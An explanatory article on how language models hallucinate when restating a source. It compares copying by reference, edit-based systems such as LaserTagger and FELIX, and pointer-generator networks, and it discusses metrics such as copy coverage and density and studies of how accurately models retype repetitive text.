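# Why copying and editing the source can reduce hallucination compared with generating text from scratch

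## What do copying, editing and hallucination mean when a model works from a source?

A language model often works from a text that someone has supplied: it summarises a report, corrects a letter, simplifies a leaflet or answers questions about a manual. The supplied text is the source, and the output should rest on it. Take a source of one sentence: "The clinic moved to Harbour Street in March after a pipe burst." A system that has to restate it might return any of these:

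- Copied: "The clinic moved to Harbour Street in March."
- Edited: "The clinic moved to Harbour Street because a pipe burst."
- Written from scratch: "A burst pipe forced the clinic out in March, and it reopened on Harbour Street days later."

The version written from scratch reads best, but only it includes a detail that appears nowhere in the source. It gives the length of the clinic's closure, and the source doesn't mention a closure at all. The edited version has a smaller problem, as it changes "after" to "because". Most readers would infer the cause anyway, but the source gives only the order of events. The copied version leaves out the pipe and adds nothing.

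### Writing one token at a time

Language models read and write in tokens, units that are a word or part of a word. To write, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the output, and repeats the calculation with the output now one token longer. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, write the step as

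yₜ ∼ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X)

where X is the input, y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens already written, and yₜ is the next one. What the model learned in training has no symbol of its own because it sits inside P: training fixed the numbers that turn an input into probabilities.

The source, the model's earlier output and its training all affect which token the model generates next. They usually make the same token likely, such as "Street" after "The clinic moved to Harbour". But after "it reopened on Harbour Street", the source has no continuation, while many training texts about relocations go on to mention a date or a delay. "Days" can then become a likely token, and once the model has generated it, "later" becomes even more likely. The model generates "days later" the same way it generates "Harbour Street", as a probable continuation, even though only the street name is in the source.

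A source can also contradict what a model learned in training. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model may then follow its training instead of the source. Training can even teach a model to add information that the source lacks. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) notes that summarisation systems mostly learn by raising the probability of human-written summaries word by word, and that journalists often include true information in these summaries that is not in the article. This kind of training does not necessarily reward a model for sticking to the article.

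Generating from scratch means producing every token of the output by this kind of prediction, including the tokens that happen to repeat the source.

### Unsupported, untrue, or both

A hallucination is output content that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues looked for hallucinated spans, or runs of words, in summaries. They did not count paraphrases or anything a reader can infer from the document, so new wording is not by itself a hallucination. People can still disagree about whether the document implies an added word such as "because".

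Unsupported content either contradicts the source or adds to it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of contradiction. An article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, but in the summary, the company exceeded them with the same revenue. "Days later" is an addition because the clinic sentence neither confirms it nor rules it out.

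"Contradiction" and "addition" are safer terms than "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", which researchers often use for roughly the same split but whose meanings have changed. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination is built from the source's own material, such as "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" in a summary of an article that presents Khan as a rival candidate for the job. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefined "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the model's training data.

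A model's output is faithful if it agrees with the source, whether or not the source is true. It is factual if it agrees with the world. Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to that document, the faithful answer is "Mars", even though it is false. A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, even though the Games did take place there.

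True but unsupported details also appear in less contrived settings. One news article that Maynez and colleagues discuss covers Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London but does not give the year of the election. The human-written summary and one model's summary both added the correct year, 2016.

Researchers disagree about whether that counts as a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are factual given the document and background knowledge, because a good summary may draw on such knowledge, though they acknowledge that the field has no consensus. But someone who reads only the output cannot tell "2016" from "days later", since the model produces both in the same way and they sound equally certain. Bang and colleagues argue that testing for factuality requires an authority outside the model, whereas testing for hallucination requires only the material the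 model had to work with. When that material is a contract or a patient's notes, it may be the only authority available.

Many writers use the word more broadly. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes both "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". Liu and colleagues trace how the meaning shifted from one sense to the other and illustrate it with a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a researcher in summarisation might well call the reply a hallucination, while a researcher in open-ended question answering might not. They propose deciding in advance what counts as the truth for a task and which authority takes precedence in a conflict, then calling an output hallucinated if any of its claims is false by that standard. Under their definition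 "days later" would be classed as "unknown" and so would not count as a hallucination, although it does under the definition of Maynez and colleagues. A reported hallucination rate therefore depends partly on whether the people counting included additions.

Copying acts directly on faithfulness alone. It carries a false sentence from the source into the output as reliably as a true one.

### Four ways source text can reach an output

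Quite different methods can produce outputs that contain the same source words. The important difference is whether a method can change a word between the source and the output.

In copying by reference, the model points to source text and a program copies it unchanged. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) did this with hospital guidelines. The model received a clinician's question and a guideline with numbered lines. It returned only the numbers of the lines needed for an answer, and a program fetched those lines. Other systems use labels or reference strings instead of line numbers. In the question-answering system described in *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), one of the models labels each token of a research paper as evidence or not evidence, and the system returns the stretches labelled as evidence. *Deterministic Quoting*, from the medical device design company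 Invetech, gives every passage a unique reference string. The model writes an answer containing quotations, and the program then looks up the reference string for each quotation and replaces the model's version with the stored passage.

A word copied by reference cannot change, because the model does not generate it. But the model may still select an irrelevant line, or cite a reference string that does not exist, in which case the lookup fails and the program can reject the quotation. Semin and colleagues add that models count badly, so they can only make an informed guess at a position in a text unless someone has written the numbers into it beforehand, as Ive and colleagues did. Any prose around the quotation is also still generated. In *Citations*, a feature of Anthropic's Claude models, the model writes the claim and adds a citation in a standard format, which software then turns into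 the cited passage from the document and its location.

Edit-based generation works on the whole source instead of extracting passages from it. *Text Generation with Text-Editing Models* (Malmi, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defines it as producing an output by predicting edit operations and applying them to the input. The edited clinic sentence requires only deleting "in March after", inserting "because" and keeping the rest. In the tagging system described in *Encode, Tag, Realize* (Malmi, Krause and colleagues, 2019), the model tags each token as keep or delete, sometimes with a phrase to add, and a program applies the tags. Kept words cannot change, so the model's mistakes occur in the deletions and insertions. A bad deletion can still alter a sentence's meaning, even though the remaining words are unchanged.

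Some models have a copy option built into the network. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, designed a summariser that weighs two possibilities at every step: generating a word from a fixed vocabulary, or copying one from the source. It computes a number between 0 and 1, p_gen, and mixes the two:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × a(w)

P_vocab(w) is the probability of generating the word w. At each step, the network assigns attention weights to the source words, and a(w) is the share of that attention on occurrences of w.

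Copying can make the right word much more likely without excluding the wrong one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the summary so far reads "The clinic moved to", p_gen is 0.3, and "Harbour" receives 0.9 of the attention. Suppose also that the vocabulary side gives "Harbour" a probability of 0.1 and "High", which is not in the source, 0.4. "Harbour" then gets 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, and "High" gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A copied word is an exact source word, but the network computes new probabilities at each step, so it can depart from a source passage halfway through.

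When a user asks an ordinary language model to quote a source or leave a paragraph alone, the model retypes the text token by token, and each token can go wrong. Semin and colleagues explain that generative models have no explicit mechanism for referring to part of their input, so they write it out again and tend to "fix" typos, capital letters or factual mistakes as they go. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, describe this kind of copying as a by-product of next-token prediction, in which a plausible wrong token can replace the right one. Instructions do not change the mechanism. Besides line numbers, Ive and colleagues tried instructing the model to return only verbatim sentences and not to paraphrase, but a model given those instructions still retypes the source.

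### Measuring how much of an output is copied

Readers usually cannot tell from the finished text alone which of these methods produced it. The standard terms, "extractive" and "abstractive", describe the text itself. An extractive output consists of passages taken from the source, usually whole sentences in summaries, while an abstractive one may use words and phrases that the source lacks. Most outputs fall somewhere between the two.

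*Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) introduced two measures of where a summary falls on that range, and later work has applied them to other kinds of output. Both start by finding the copied fragments. A program begins at the first word of the output and finds the longest run of words from that point that also occurs unbroken in the source. It marks the run as a fragment, even if it is only one word long, and continues after it. If the word at the current position does not occur in the source, the program marks it as new and moves to the next word.

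Write |A| for the length of the output and |f| for the length of a fragment f. (Grusky and colleagues use A for the article and S for the summary; Long and colleagues use A for the answer, as here.) Then:

copy coverage = (1/|A|) × Σ |f|

copy density = (1/|A|) × Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the output's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the average fragment length across all words in the output, where each word counts as the length of the copied fragment it belongs to, or as zero if it is new, so long fragments get more weight.

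The edited clinic sentence has ten words. It copies two fragments from the source, "The clinic moved to Harbour Street" (six words) and "a pipe burst" (three words), and adds "because". Its coverage is (6 + 3)/10 = 0.9 and its density is (6² + 3²)/10 = 4.5. The table compares it with the other two outputs and with another sentence made by rearranging the source. Capitals and punctuation don't affect the scores.

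| Output | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic moved to Harbour Street in March. | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| The clinic moved to Harbour Street because a pipe burst. | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| A burst pipe forced the clinic out in March, and it reopened on Harbour Street days later. | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| The pipe burst after the clinic moved to Harbour Street in March. | 1.00 | 5.83 |

Density has no fixed maximum. If the whole output is a single copied fragment, its density equals its length, so a long exact quotation scores higher than a short one.

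The rearranged sentence shows a more serious limit. Grusky and colleagues introduced density because an output can have high coverage and still rearrange the source's words to convey something the source does not. Density detects many such cases, but it misses this one. The sentence takes every word from the source and has a higher density than the edited sentence, yet it puts the burst pipe after the move instead of before it.

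## How does building the output from edits keep unsupported words out?

LaserTagger, the tagging system that Malmi and colleagues built at Google in 2019, can only output words that it keeps from the source or takes from a list of 500 phrases compiled before it received the source, so it cannot output a name that is in neither place. How much this protects a reader depends on what is on the list, and other edit-based systems have a less restrictive list or none at all.

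### Turning two sentences into one

*Encode, Tag and Realize* (Malmi and Krause, 2020), a blog post about LaserTagger, illustrates the method with sentence fusion, which merges separate sentences into one that reads well. The source is "Turing was born in 1912 . Turing died in 1954 .", with a space before each full stop because each full stop is a separate token.

The system first encodes the source with BERT, a network that Google had already trained on a large body of text. BERT processes both sentences together and computes a list of numbers for each token that reflects its context. A smaller component then uses those numbers to tag every token KEEP or DELETE. Either tag can also carry a phrase to insert before the token. Malmi and colleagues built one version that chooses all the tags at once, and a slower, more accurate one that works from left to right and takes the previous tag into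 account. Finally, a program applies the tags by fixed rules and corrects capitalization at the start of sentences.

| Source tokens | Tag | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Turing was born in 1912 | KEEP on each token | Turing was born in 1912 |
| . | DELETE, with "and he" in front | and he |
| Turing | DELETE | (nothing) |
| died in 1954 . | KEEP on each token | died in 1954 . |

The model copies 9 of the output's 11 tokens from the source, including both years, and adds only "and he". It never generates "1912", so it cannot write "1921" instead.

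Even so, one of those two words, "he", is not supported by the source, which doesn't indicate whether Turing was a man. The model supplied the pronoun from its training. It is correct here, but Malmi and colleagues list wrong pronouns among LaserTagger's mistakes. They suggest a safer design in which the model would only tag a name for replacement and the program would look up the pronoun in a database. The program could then leave the name unchanged whenever it had no reliable answer.

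### Where the 500 phrases come from

The list is the system's insertion vocabulary. Malmi and colleagues derived it from training pairs of a source and a target, which is the output the system should learn to produce. For each pair, a program finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. In the Turing pair, that is the nine kept tokens. The system would have to insert the rest of the target, here "and he". The program counts how many pairs need each phrase inserted and keeps the 500 most frequent phrases.

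Counting is a shortcut for choosing the list of phrases, V. Let Aᵢ be the set of phrases that pair i needs. The system can rebuild the pair's target only if all of those phrases are on the list (Aᵢ ⊆ V). The ideal V would allow this for as many pairs as possible with at most 500 phrases, but Malmi and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that always succeeds. They also considered repeatedly adding the phrase that completes the most pairs. That method handles brackets badly, because a target that needs "(" nearly always needs ")" as well, and neither completes many pairs by itself.

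They chose 500 phrases after trying several sizes on sentence fusion, where the share of outputs that exactly matched the target stopped rising at about that point. Combined with two basic tags, these phrases give the model roughly 1,000 options for each source token. A model that writes from scratch typically picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

For fusion, the most frequent phrases are mainly connectives and pronouns, such as "and", "because", "although", "he" and "his". For grammar correction, they are words like "the", "a", "to" and "of". A particular surname or year would get onto the list only if many targets contained it while their sources did not. If it is neither on the list nor in the source, no combination of LaserTagger's tags can produce it, so its probability is zero. A network that can both copy and generate words is less restricted. In the earlier example,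 such a network still gave the wrong street name a probability of 0.12.

Malmi and Krause add that people can edit the list by hand, and some users would have good reason to. One of the 15 most frequent insertions for fusion is "because", the word that turned a sequence of events into a cause in the edited clinic sentence. For short summaries, the top 15 include "n't", which can reverse a statement on its own. A list of common phrases therefore blocks invented names, dates and figures much better than it blocks invented relations between things the source mentions.

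The list can also contain ordinary content words that do not fit. Given "He carried a bow . He was Nerva .", LaserTagger produced "Receiving a bow , he was Nerva ." Malmi and colleagues saw several such insertions, which left sentences ungrammatical or odd.

### What a fixed list cannot write

The same restriction also rules out many faithful changes. To measure this limitation, Malmi and colleagues calculated how often the system could exactly rebuild a training example's target with 500 phrases. It could do so for 85% of examples in sentence fusion, 40% in correcting language learners' grammar, and 31% in splitting a long Wikipedia sentence into shorter ones.

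For summaries of texts one or two sentences long, they report 89%, but that figure is doubtful. In *Felix*, Mallinson, Severyn and colleagues (2020) applied LaserTagger to the same summarisation dataset with a list of the same size and got 17%, which left about 4,500 usable training pairs out of 26,000. The two papers agree on sentence fusion, so a general difference in how they counted probably doesn't explain the gap. Mallinson and colleagues also measured 37% for simplifying sentences and 35% for correcting machine translations.

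Grammar correction shows why the share can be low even when the changes are small. To correct a misspelt word, the system has to delete it and insert the right one, which must be on the list. If it isn't, the system can only leave the mistake, delete the word or insert something else, so a restricted vocabulary can lead to wrong words as well as prevent them. In one learner's sentence, LaserTagger replaced "interesedt" with "play", giving "If you are play, find me at 8 clock near the cinema entrance."

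Reordering is another weak point. As Mallinson and colleagues explain, a plain tagging system can turn "John and Mary" into "Mary and John" only by deleting "and Mary" and then inserting "Mary and" before "John". With a fixed list of phrases, that works only if "Mary and" is on the list. About one in ten of the fusion examples needs its two source sentences swapped, so Malmi and colleagues added a SWAP tag for this one task. Without it, the share of outputs that exactly matched the target fell from 53.8% to 46.4%.

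These shares understate what the system can do with a new source, because an output can differ from the target and still be acceptable. For example, a comma may do if the target has a semicolon and the list does not. Some targets are also poor examples of the task. Malmi and colleagues think the 31% for splitting reflects Wikipedia editors who made other changes to a sentence while splitting it. But they accept that their approach does not suit summaries that paraphrase the source completely, because the system would have no source text to keep.

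### Systems that insert more freely

Some researchers found the fixed list too restrictive and relaxed it to different degrees. *Hierarchical Context Tagging for Utterance Rewriting* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that rewrites the latest message in a conversation so that it can be understood by itself, often by restoring a name the speaker left out. The system can insert a template such as "besides _" and fill the gap with words copied from the conversation, so it can add names that are on no list, but only if they already occur in the conversation.

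FELIX, a system by Mallinson and colleagues, uses two networks, both versions of BERT. The first tags the source words to keep or delete, orders the kept words by linking each one to the word that should follow it, and marks gaps for new words. The second fills all the gaps at once with any words from its vocabulary. In the paper's example, which turns "The big very loud cat" into "The noisy large cat", the first network keeps "The" and "cat" and marks a two-word gap between them, and the second fills it with "noisy large". The second network also receives the deleted words, which can guide its choice, but no rule prevents it from adding a name or a number that the source lacks.

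FELIX can rebuild any target text because it can insert any word, and it needs fewer insertions because it can also move words. Inserted tokens made up 9% of the target text in sentence fusion and 17% in correcting machine translations. In a version without reordering, these shares rose to 15% and 42%, because every word that had to move was instead deleted and inserted again.

Reordering also works with a fixed phrase list. A variant of FELIX that used LaserTagger's 500 phrases but could also move source words was able to rebuild 95% of the fusion targets and 48% of the short summaries, compared with 85% and 17% for LaserTagger. Moving words therefore recovers much of what LaserTagger gives up, without letting in arbitrary words. But a system that can put source words in any order could reverse the two events in the clinic sentence without inserting anything.

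*EditNTS* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that simplifies sentences by going through the source one word at a time. At each step, it keeps the word, deletes it, adds one of 30,000 words, or stops. After adding a word, it stays at the same place in the source, so it can add several in a row. If it stops early, a program keeps the rest of the source, which makes copying the default.

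Training strongly affects how much EditNTS inserts. Dong and colleagues trained three versions, each giving one kind of edit ten times the weight of the others. The share of new words was 13% when they favoured keeping and 56% when they favoured adding, although the vocabulary and the available edits were the same. The training data can also encourage insertion. In the largest of their three datasets, turning the sources into the targets involves adding about 2.1 million words and keeping 2.8 million, so more than 40% of the words in the targets are insertions.

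*Levenshtein Transformer* (Gu, Wang and Zhao, 2019) describes a system that revises text in rounds. In each round, it deletes tokens, inserts placeholders and replaces each placeholder with a token from its full vocabulary. It stops when a round changes nothing or when it reaches a set limit. It may delete a word that it kept in the previous round. The same system can edit an existing text, such as a machine translation with a few mistakes, or generate from scratch by starting with an empty text and inserting every token.

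Mallinson, Adamek and colleagues (2022), in *EdiT5*, mainly wanted speed. Their system tags and reorders the source words much as FELIX does, but it writes its insertions one token after another, first giving a position and then the words that belong there. With x for the source, y for the output and d₁, d₂, … for the inserted tokens, the probability of an output is

P(y | x) = P(tags | x) × P(order | tags, x) × Π P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁, tags, order, x)

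The product at the end is an ordinary language model's token-by-token prediction, limited to the inserted tokens. The system generated an average of 5.8 tokens for an output of 41.1 tokens in sentence fusion, and 4.6 for an output of 24.7 in grammar correction.

The design doesn't force those numbers to be low. The system could produce any output by deleting the whole source and writing everything itself, and it has to do so when the source and the output have no words in common. Mallinson and colleagues prepared the training examples so that each one keeps as many source tokens as possible, and the model learned to do the same. As in FELIX and EditNTS, the tendency to keep source text comes from training.

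| System | What it can insert | Can it reorder source words? | Can it insert a name that is not in the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaserTagger | 500 phrases | No, apart from swapping two sentences | Only if the name is on the list |
| Jin and colleagues' tagger | Templates with gaps for copied words | Yes | Only if a template contains it |
| FELIX with a fixed list | 500 phrases | Yes | Only if the name is on the list |
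| FELIX | Any words, in marked gaps | Yes | Yes |
| EditNTS | Any of 30,000 words | No | Yes, if it is one of them |
| Levenshtein Transformer | Any tokens | No | Yes |
| EdiT5 | Any tokens | Yes | Yes |

Edit-based systems all copy the words they keep unchanged, but they differ in what they can add. In their 2022 tutorial, Malmi and colleagues link lower hallucination to systems with a restricted list of phrases, or with fixed rules for changing word endings, because such systems cannot produce arbitrary text. An edit-based system without these restrictions could still add a name that isn't in the source.

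### Unsupported words in the training targets

A restricted insertion vocabulary also affects what the model learns, because it determines which training examples the system can use. This matters because the target texts often contain words that the source doesn't support.

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues measured how often summaries contain unsupported words. They used XSum, a collection of about 227,000 BBC articles, where each article's summary is the one-sentence introduction its journalist wrote. For each of 500 articles, they collected the journalist's sentence and summaries from four systems of the time. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in each of the 2,500 summaries. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common.

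By that standard, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained a hallucination. For the systems trained on summaries like these, the rate ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%. The systems' figures are out of date because current models are far stronger, but the figure for the human summaries describes a dataset that researchers kept using for years.

The totals were similar, but the types of hallucination differed. Only 7.4% of the journalists' summaries misrepresented material from the article, compared with 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries. Most of the journalists' hallucinations were additions, which Maynez and colleagues presumed were true because the journalists knew the story. The systems had learned to add details too, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge, and over 90% of their additions were false.

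Changing the training data can test whether hallucinations in the targets cause those in the outputs. Similar rates in the two are weaker evidence, since a model could hallucinate for other reasons. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports an experiment that kept only the XSum examples in which every name and number in the summary also occurs in the article, leaving 62,700 of 204,000 training examples. The researchers trained PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on each set. On articles whose human summaries passed the same check, the share of names and numbers in the model's summaries that came from the article was 80% with the full set and 89% with the smaller one. Human ratings of faithfulness rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5. On articles whose human summaries included outside names or numbers, the share rose from 36% to 50%.

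So the targets were only part of the cause. After the filtering, PEGASUS still generated the claim that Walsall had signed "Declan Leahy", a footballer whose first name is Luke.

The same researchers also tried blocking unsupported names and numbers directly. One of their models first writes a plan listing the names and numbers it will use, then writes the summary from that plan. A program removed everything from the plan that did not occur in the article, and the model wrote its summary from what was left. On articles whose human summaries used no outside names or numbers, the share of names and numbers supported by the article rose from 75% to 94%, but human ratings hardly changed (4.13 before and 4.09 after). On the other articles, the ratings rose from 3.31 to 3.53. LaserTagger's restriction is stricter because it applies to every inserted word, but this result suggests that supported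 names don't guarantee a faithful text.

Noisy targets also occur outside BBC news. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) reports that in clinical summarisation, only 60% of the entities in the human-written summaries could be found in the source. *CaPE* (2021) reports that noise in the training data correlates with hallucination in the resulting model.

As a side effect of its design, LaserTagger drops training examples whose targets cannot be rebuilt from the tags and the 500 phrases. If a target includes "2016" but the article does not, rebuilding it would require a phrase that is unlikely to be on the list, so the model would probably not train on that example. Malmi and colleagues suggest that this filtering may remove low-quality targets.

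In sentence splitting, LaserTagger's filter removes 69% of the training examples. The dataset does contain harmful examples. *WikiSplit++* (2024) reports that models writing from scratch hallucinate less when trained without the examples whose short sentences do not follow from the long one. That filter tests meaning, but LaserTagger's tests only wording, so it discards a faithful target that needs one rare synonym and keeps an unfaithful one that adds only common words such as "because".

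Indirect filters like this can miss many noisy examples. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) examines another, which drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict, on the assumption that these are the noisy ones. This filter reduced unsupported names but left many, because noisy examples were not always harder to predict than clean ones. Any filter also leaves less training data and less variety in the targets, as *CaPE* points out.

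Systems that can insert any word lack even this rough filtering. FELIX and EdiT5 can rebuild every target, including the one with "2016", so unless someone cleans the data first, they learn to sometimes fill a gap with information from outside the source.

### How many words are at risk

Systems with an open vocabulary still have one advantage over writing from scratch, which is that they predict fewer words. An example with invented rates shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each predicted word has the same probability p of being unsupported, whatever the other words are. The chance that n predicted words include at least one unsupported word is then

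1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each predicted word has a 0.2% risk of being unsupported, a 400-word text written from scratch has a 55% chance of containing at least one unsupported word. If an editing system keeps 380 words from the source and inserts 20, the chance is 4%. But inserted words are probably riskier than average, since they don't come from the source. If they are five times as risky, at 1% each, the chance is 18%.

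Twenty insertions in 400 words is also a modest number. If EdiT5's proportion in sentence fusion held for a text of this length, there would be about 56 insertions. At a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one unsupported insertion would rise to 43%. Editing therefore helps more when the task requires the system to add less.

The formula wrongly assumes that errors are independent. Once a model had written "days" in the clinic example, "later" was likely to follow. When errors cluster like this, fewer texts contain errors than the formula predicts, but those that do tend to contain several. The calculation also ignores wrong deletions, which an editing system can make at any word of the source.

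The calculation also favours editing by giving all 400 words of the text written from scratch the same risk, although most of them may repeat the source. Suppose instead that this text also consists of 380 repeated words and 20 new ones, and that each new word has a 1% risk of error under both methods. If each repeated word goes wrong 0.2% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 62% from scratch and 18% with editing. If a repeated word goes wrong only 0.01% of the time, the chance from scratch falls to 21%, and editing has almost no advantage. When both methods add the same words, the whole difference between them comes from mistakes in reproducing the other 380. However, a model writing from scratch may add more than 20 new words, because nothing holds it to the source's wording.

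## Does a model that retypes the source copy it accurately?

Editing has the biggest advantage over writing from scratch when a model often makes mistakes in repeating source text. Measured error rates depend heavily on the text. Some models copy long strings of random letters almost without error but fail to copy a single letter repeated 300 times.

### Networks with a separate copying part

In the mid-2010s, researchers tried to make copying more reliable by building it into the network. One example is the pointer-generator network of See and colleagues, the summariser that mixes generating and copying in proportions set by p_gen. It always leaves some chance of a wrong word. To compute the probability of generating each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, it exponentiates a score for each word and divides by the total, and an exponential is never zero. Because p_gen is never quite zero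 either, every word in the vocabulary keeps some probability at every step. So does every word in the source, because the network computes attention in the same way.

In use, p_gen averaged 0.17, so most of the weight went to copying, and the network reproduced whole article sentences 35% of the time. Copying helped most with rare words. In one article, Nigeria's new president was confident that his administration could "thwart criminals". A similar network without the copy option replaced "thwart" with the more common "destabilize" and continued with "nigeria's economy", so its summary described a threat that appears nowhere in the article. It also could not write the president's name, Muhammadu Buhari, which was not in its vocabulary, while the pointer-generator network got both right.

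The network still made a different mistake in one summary, which says Buhari plans to fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria". The article places violence in the northeast, but corruption in the country as a whole. The network copied every word of the claim, but joined the end of one sentence to the start of another. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, trace factual errors in such summaries to the network moving incorrectly between parts of an article in this way.

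*Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) introduced a related network, CopyNet. It scores each vocabulary word and each source word, then turns all the scores into probabilities together, so raising the probability of copying lowers the probability of generating. After copying a word, it uses that word's location in the source to help predict the next one. This favours the word that follows in the source and helps the network copy whole phrases.

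"Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning" tested a network called CopyNet on strings of random symbols. Each of 200 rules changed the fixed part of a string and kept a variable part of up to 15 symbols. CopyNet produced the exact output for 94% of the strings with one part to copy, compared with 69% for a network that had attention but no copy option. With two parts to copy, the figures were 78% and 3%. CopyNet therefore still got more than a fifth of the harder strings wrong, even though it was trained only for this task.

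SeqCopyNet, a later design from *Sequential Copying Networks* (2018), came closer to copying by reference. It first determines whether to copy, then selects the start and end of a stretch of the source. It cannot change a word within that stretch, though it can select the wrong stretch.

### How current models copy

Most current language models have no separate part for copying. They learn to do it with attention heads, components that weigh the earlier tokens at each step and pass on information from some of them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can work together to copy. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The later one, the induction head, uses these records to find a place where the current token occurred before, attends to the token that came next, and raises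 its probability. In short:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely because "sat" followed "cat" earlier. The same rule works for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training, so a model can copy an unfamiliar name or a random string.

The evidence for this account is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small models, which made them much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse. Disabling the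 same number of other heads had little or no effect.

An induction head only raises the probability of the right token, so the model can still produce a different one, as a pointer-generator network can. Other parts of the model also influence the prediction, including what the model learned in training about which words usually go together.

Matching also works badly when the source repeats itself. Suppose the source is "The clinic moved to Harbour Street. The pharmacy moved to High Street." and the model has copied it as far as "The pharmacy moved to". The last two words, "moved to", appear in the source before both "Harbour" and "High". Matching a third word, "pharmacy", leaves only "High". The more wording two passages share, the more of its output the model has to match to tell them apart.

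In a run of identical letters, a longer match hardly helps the model find its place in the source. If the source is "bbbbbb" and the output so far is "bbb", those three letters match the source in four places. In three of them the next letter is another b, and in the fourth the source ends. The model will write the right letter, but the matched text doesn't show how many more to write.

A model could avoid this by copying by position, taking the tenth source token when it writes the tenth output token. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is awkward for current models because they mostly represent positions as distances between tokens. The distance from an output token back to its original depends on the length of the source, so the model has to work out a new distance for each source. It is slightly over 100 tokens for a 100-token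 source and slightly over 2,000 for a 2,000-token one.

Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer model with the usual kinds of position encoding cannot copy every binary string of up to five digits, but that two layers are enough for much longer strings. Current models have many layers, so their design does not prevent exact copying. In small models trained to copy, they also found attention patterns that suggest a mixture of both methods, in which matching can lead the model to a similar passage in the wrong place.

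### Tests with repetitive text

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on strings made of two symbols. They built some strings by starting with one digit and repeatedly joining two copies of the string with a random digit between them. For example, "0" might become "010", then "0101010", then "010101000101010". In other strings, 95% of the letters were "a" and the rest were "b". The strings were 128 to 4,095 symbols long.

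In a second task, which was more like office work, the models had to rewrite 200 to 500 comma-separated numbers as a Python list. The numbers came from simulated signals, such as the motion of a swinging pendulum, and repeated every 2 to 10 values.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. To test repetition separately from length, Wen and colleagues also built 1,000-letter strings by repeating a block of 4 to 10 letters and then changing some letters at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus were less likely to copy a string correctly the more intact blocks it contained, as one would expect if the models rely on matching.

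Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, asked models to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters, some made of random letters and others of long runs of the same letter. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copied the random strings almost perfectly but did much worse on the repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. It stopped too early on other strings, and 112 times it returned nothing, though never for a random string.

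Copying is difficult partly because models process text as tokens, which can contain several letters, rather than letter by letter. Guo and colleagues show that one of OpenAI's tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb" and 302 b's into the same 75 tokens plus one "bb". To copy either string, the model has to keep track of how many identical tokens it has already written.

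Both groups also trained small models with other ways of representing position, and the results support their explanation. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column, starting a new row at every line break. If the source and the copy both begin on new lines, each copied token has the same column as its original, however long the source is. They trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters that differed only in how they represented position, then trained both further on strings of up to 1,000 tokens, most of which had one symbol much more common than the other. On such strings, the standard model copied almost all at 1,000 tokens, 27% at 2,000 and none at 4,000. The model with rows and columns copied 100%, 100% and 92%.

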